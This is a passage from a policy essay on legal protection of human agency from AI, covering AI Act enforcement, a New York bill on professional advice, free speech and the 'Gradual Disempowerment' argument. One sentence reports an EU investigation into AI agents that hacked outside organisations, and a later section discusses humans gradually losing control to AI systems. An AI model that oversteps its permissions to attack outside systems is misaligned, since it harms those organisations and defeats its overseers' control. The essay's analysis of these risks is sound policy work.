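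No human in the firm decides whom to dismiss, a wrong that laws on automated decisions already address. But the managers' power to set prices belonged to the owners, who were entitled to take it back. A clause protecting only authority "over one's own life or over public decisions" would still cover citizens whose town council no longer deliberates. It would also let the firm automate its prices, budgets and strategy, as long as a person really decided on dismissals. Automating this much seems acceptable for one firm, though perhaps not for every firm at once.

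### Objections and replies

Even with these revisions, the clause depends on vague words such as "substantially" and "meaningful". American courts can strike down a law if people cannot tell what it forbids, although the Supreme Court tolerated some vagueness in the village ordinance on drug pipes. Describing AI agents accurately is also difficult. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examined eleven legal and policy frameworks and found persistent technical errors in how they describe agents. They argue that the AI Act's fixed "intended purpose" suits agents badly because an agent works out its own steps, which its developer cannot foresee.

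That last point is overstated. A company that lets an agent make payments can foresee that some will be mistaken, even if it may not foresee which ones. Osmond and Jego are more convincing when they say that regulators should look at the instructions, permissions and surrounding code that determine what an agent can do. An authority could publish worked examples for these, which would reduce the vagueness more than another definition would.

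Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States, because chatbots influence people mostly with words. New York's bill S7263 would make AI developers liable when their models give the kind of advice that licensed professionals give, such as legal or medical advice. It left a Senate committee on 4 March 2026. Londoño (2026), in *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI*, objects that people on low incomes would lose the only advice they can afford, and that companies would be liable even if they warned users about the model's limits. He suspects the bill protects professionals' earnings more than it protects users.

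The constitutional question is open. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to give speech less protection just because a professional is speaking. Justice Byron White's opinion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) distinguished advice tailored to one client, which a state may license, from publications addressed to everyone. A chatbot can provide both, explaining eviction law in general and then telling a particular tenant which form to file. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech.

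The illustrative clause is easier to defend than S7263 because it concerns how a system influences people, not which subjects it discusses. A chatbot that gave a tenant a strong, honest argument for staying in her flat would not breach it. But a ban on manipulative sentences still restricts speech, and a judge would ask whether a warning could achieve the same result. A warning often could for general information, but not for a user whom the chatbot has persuaded that it is the only one who cares about him. A narrower New York bill might cover only systems that pose as licensed professionals or file documents for the user, which would leave tenants free to ask about the law.

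The exception for chosen functions mostly answers critics of paternalism, who will say that adults may spend their time as they please. So does the sanction, because an order to add a working exit takes nothing away from a contented viewer. The objection still applies when officials claim to know that users did not "freely" choose. An authority should need evidence from the users themselves, such as repeated failed attempts to stop, before it overrides their choice.

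A prohibition can also deprive people of benefits. Polyp-detection software, for example, might improve patients' health while making doctors less skilled. Under paragraph 1(c), the authority must compare a product with a reasonable alternative. It could therefore require the maths tutor that gives hints in place of the one that gives answers, but it could not ban tutoring software for making students rely on it. This protects most of the benefits, but it also permits any loss of skill that no reasonable design could avoid, which some supporters of the principle would find hard to accept.

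American states face political pressure as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California still enacted SB 947 nine months later, but the threat of a lawsuit makes broad laws riskier to pass. The order also proposed a federal law that would leave state child-safety rules alone, so a state that wants to protect human agency would be safest starting with children.

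### The record of the AI Act's bans

Europe has had binding bans since 2 February 2025, but by early December 2026 no authority appears to have fined anyone under them. The main reason is that the rules on enforcing the bans took effect later. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gave their start date as 2 August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with websites that describe fines in early 2026. People could in principle rely on the bans in national courts from the start, though.

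Many governments were also late to designate their authorities. The deadline was August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). When the Commission asked member states whether the list of bans needed changing, most of those that took part said it did not, in part because they had almost no practical experience of enforcing the bans.

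The Commission's AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority, which might still be hiring staff, would supervise a loan broker's chatbot built on another company's model.

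The first visible enforcement concerns other parts of the Act. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it became public that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Those cases are about humans losing control of AI. Four months is too short to conclude that the ban on manipulation has failed, and a ban can deter companies without producing fines. But no real case has yet tested whether an authority can prove material distortion and significant harm.

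### Losses that nobody designed

Every rule considered so far needs a company that makes or uses a harmful product. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose most of its influence without any such product. Their argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.

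Premise 2: They do so partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.

Premise 3: If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.

Premise 4: Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.

Premise 5: The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.

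Conclusion: If the drift continues, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The second premise distinguishes this from ordinary automation. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its output for over a century, so firms have needed people as customers and staff. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can neglect its citizens. Each firm adopts AI because its competitors do, so this outcome can arise without anyone wanting it.

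*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, disputes the third premise. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own shares and land, and governments could tax the earnings of AI systems. Power might then be concentrated among very few people, but humans would still hold it. The critic guesses that AI that does what its makers want is a tenth as likely to disempower everyone as the world is to suffer extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Handing decisions to reliable AI could also be good, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

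*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that each proposed safeguard relies on a system that is also weakening. Shareholders without wages depend on the state to enforce their property rights, but the state no longer depends on their work. People can also keep formal power but lose real control. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say over them. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, rather than through gradual change alone.

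That history supports a different criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that such scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may strike, vote or riot long before they lose their influence, and AI adoption could slow, split between countries or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt the conclusion as a forecast, but it is weaker as reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and surveillance could make protest less effective, and resistance succeeds only if enough people notice in time.

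The critical notes suggest waiting, since gradual problems leave time to understand and correct them. Waiting would be sensible if people kept the means of correction, but the argument is that they might lose them. Whether a few owners would remain in charge matters less to a rule on human agency than to a forecast of catastrophe, because if a few hundred people decided everything, the other eight billion would still have lost their agency.

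### What a wider rule could reach

The illustrative clause would not stop this process. Suppose 10,000 equal-sized firms replace staff until workers' share of the economy falls from 60% to 30%. Each firm accounts for 0.003 percentage points of the fall, which no court would call a substantial reduction. No firm intended the total fall, and each can show that it would have lost customers if it had kept its staff.

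A rule based on effects covers somewhat more cases than a ban on harmful design, but only while one company's effect is large enough to identify. If most drivers in a city use the same navigation app, an authority can hold its provider responsible for the effects on side streets. It cannot do that when the effects come from 10,000 firms combined. Governments deal with comparable problems in pollution by charging every source, without proving which source caused which illness.

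Kulveit and colleagues suggest several policies of this kind. Governments could tax AI revenues progressively to support people and pay for human participation in important sectors, require human oversight of critical decisions, and restrict what AI systems may own. To know when to act, they could track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, or how far legislation has become too complex for people to follow. A law could make a tax rise automatically when a published indicator crosses a threshold. Companies would dispute the indicator, but they could not avoid the tax by denying that they intended to diminish or replace human agency.

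These measures have drawbacks that a ban on manipulation does not. The more profit companies lose to a limit, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that imposes limits may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most such limits to serve as "stopgaps". Redistribution can make the problem worse, because people who live on state payments have less leverage over the state. A tax on AI would protect people's incomes better than their agency unless they also kept some power that the government could not withdraw, for example through a legislature with the time and staff to rewrite what its software drafts.

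Because competition between countries drives part of this process, some remedies would need international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek such an agreement, a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check them; and AI should serve good ends such as medicine and be kept from bad actors.

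The first guardrail protects human control of AI, which is different from human agency. The third would suit the protection of agency better if the independent experts also had to test for manipulation and lasting dependence. Even the existing text faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a Politico report. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the British government is putting the international agreement ahead of the domestic bill that Parliament's human rights committee wants.
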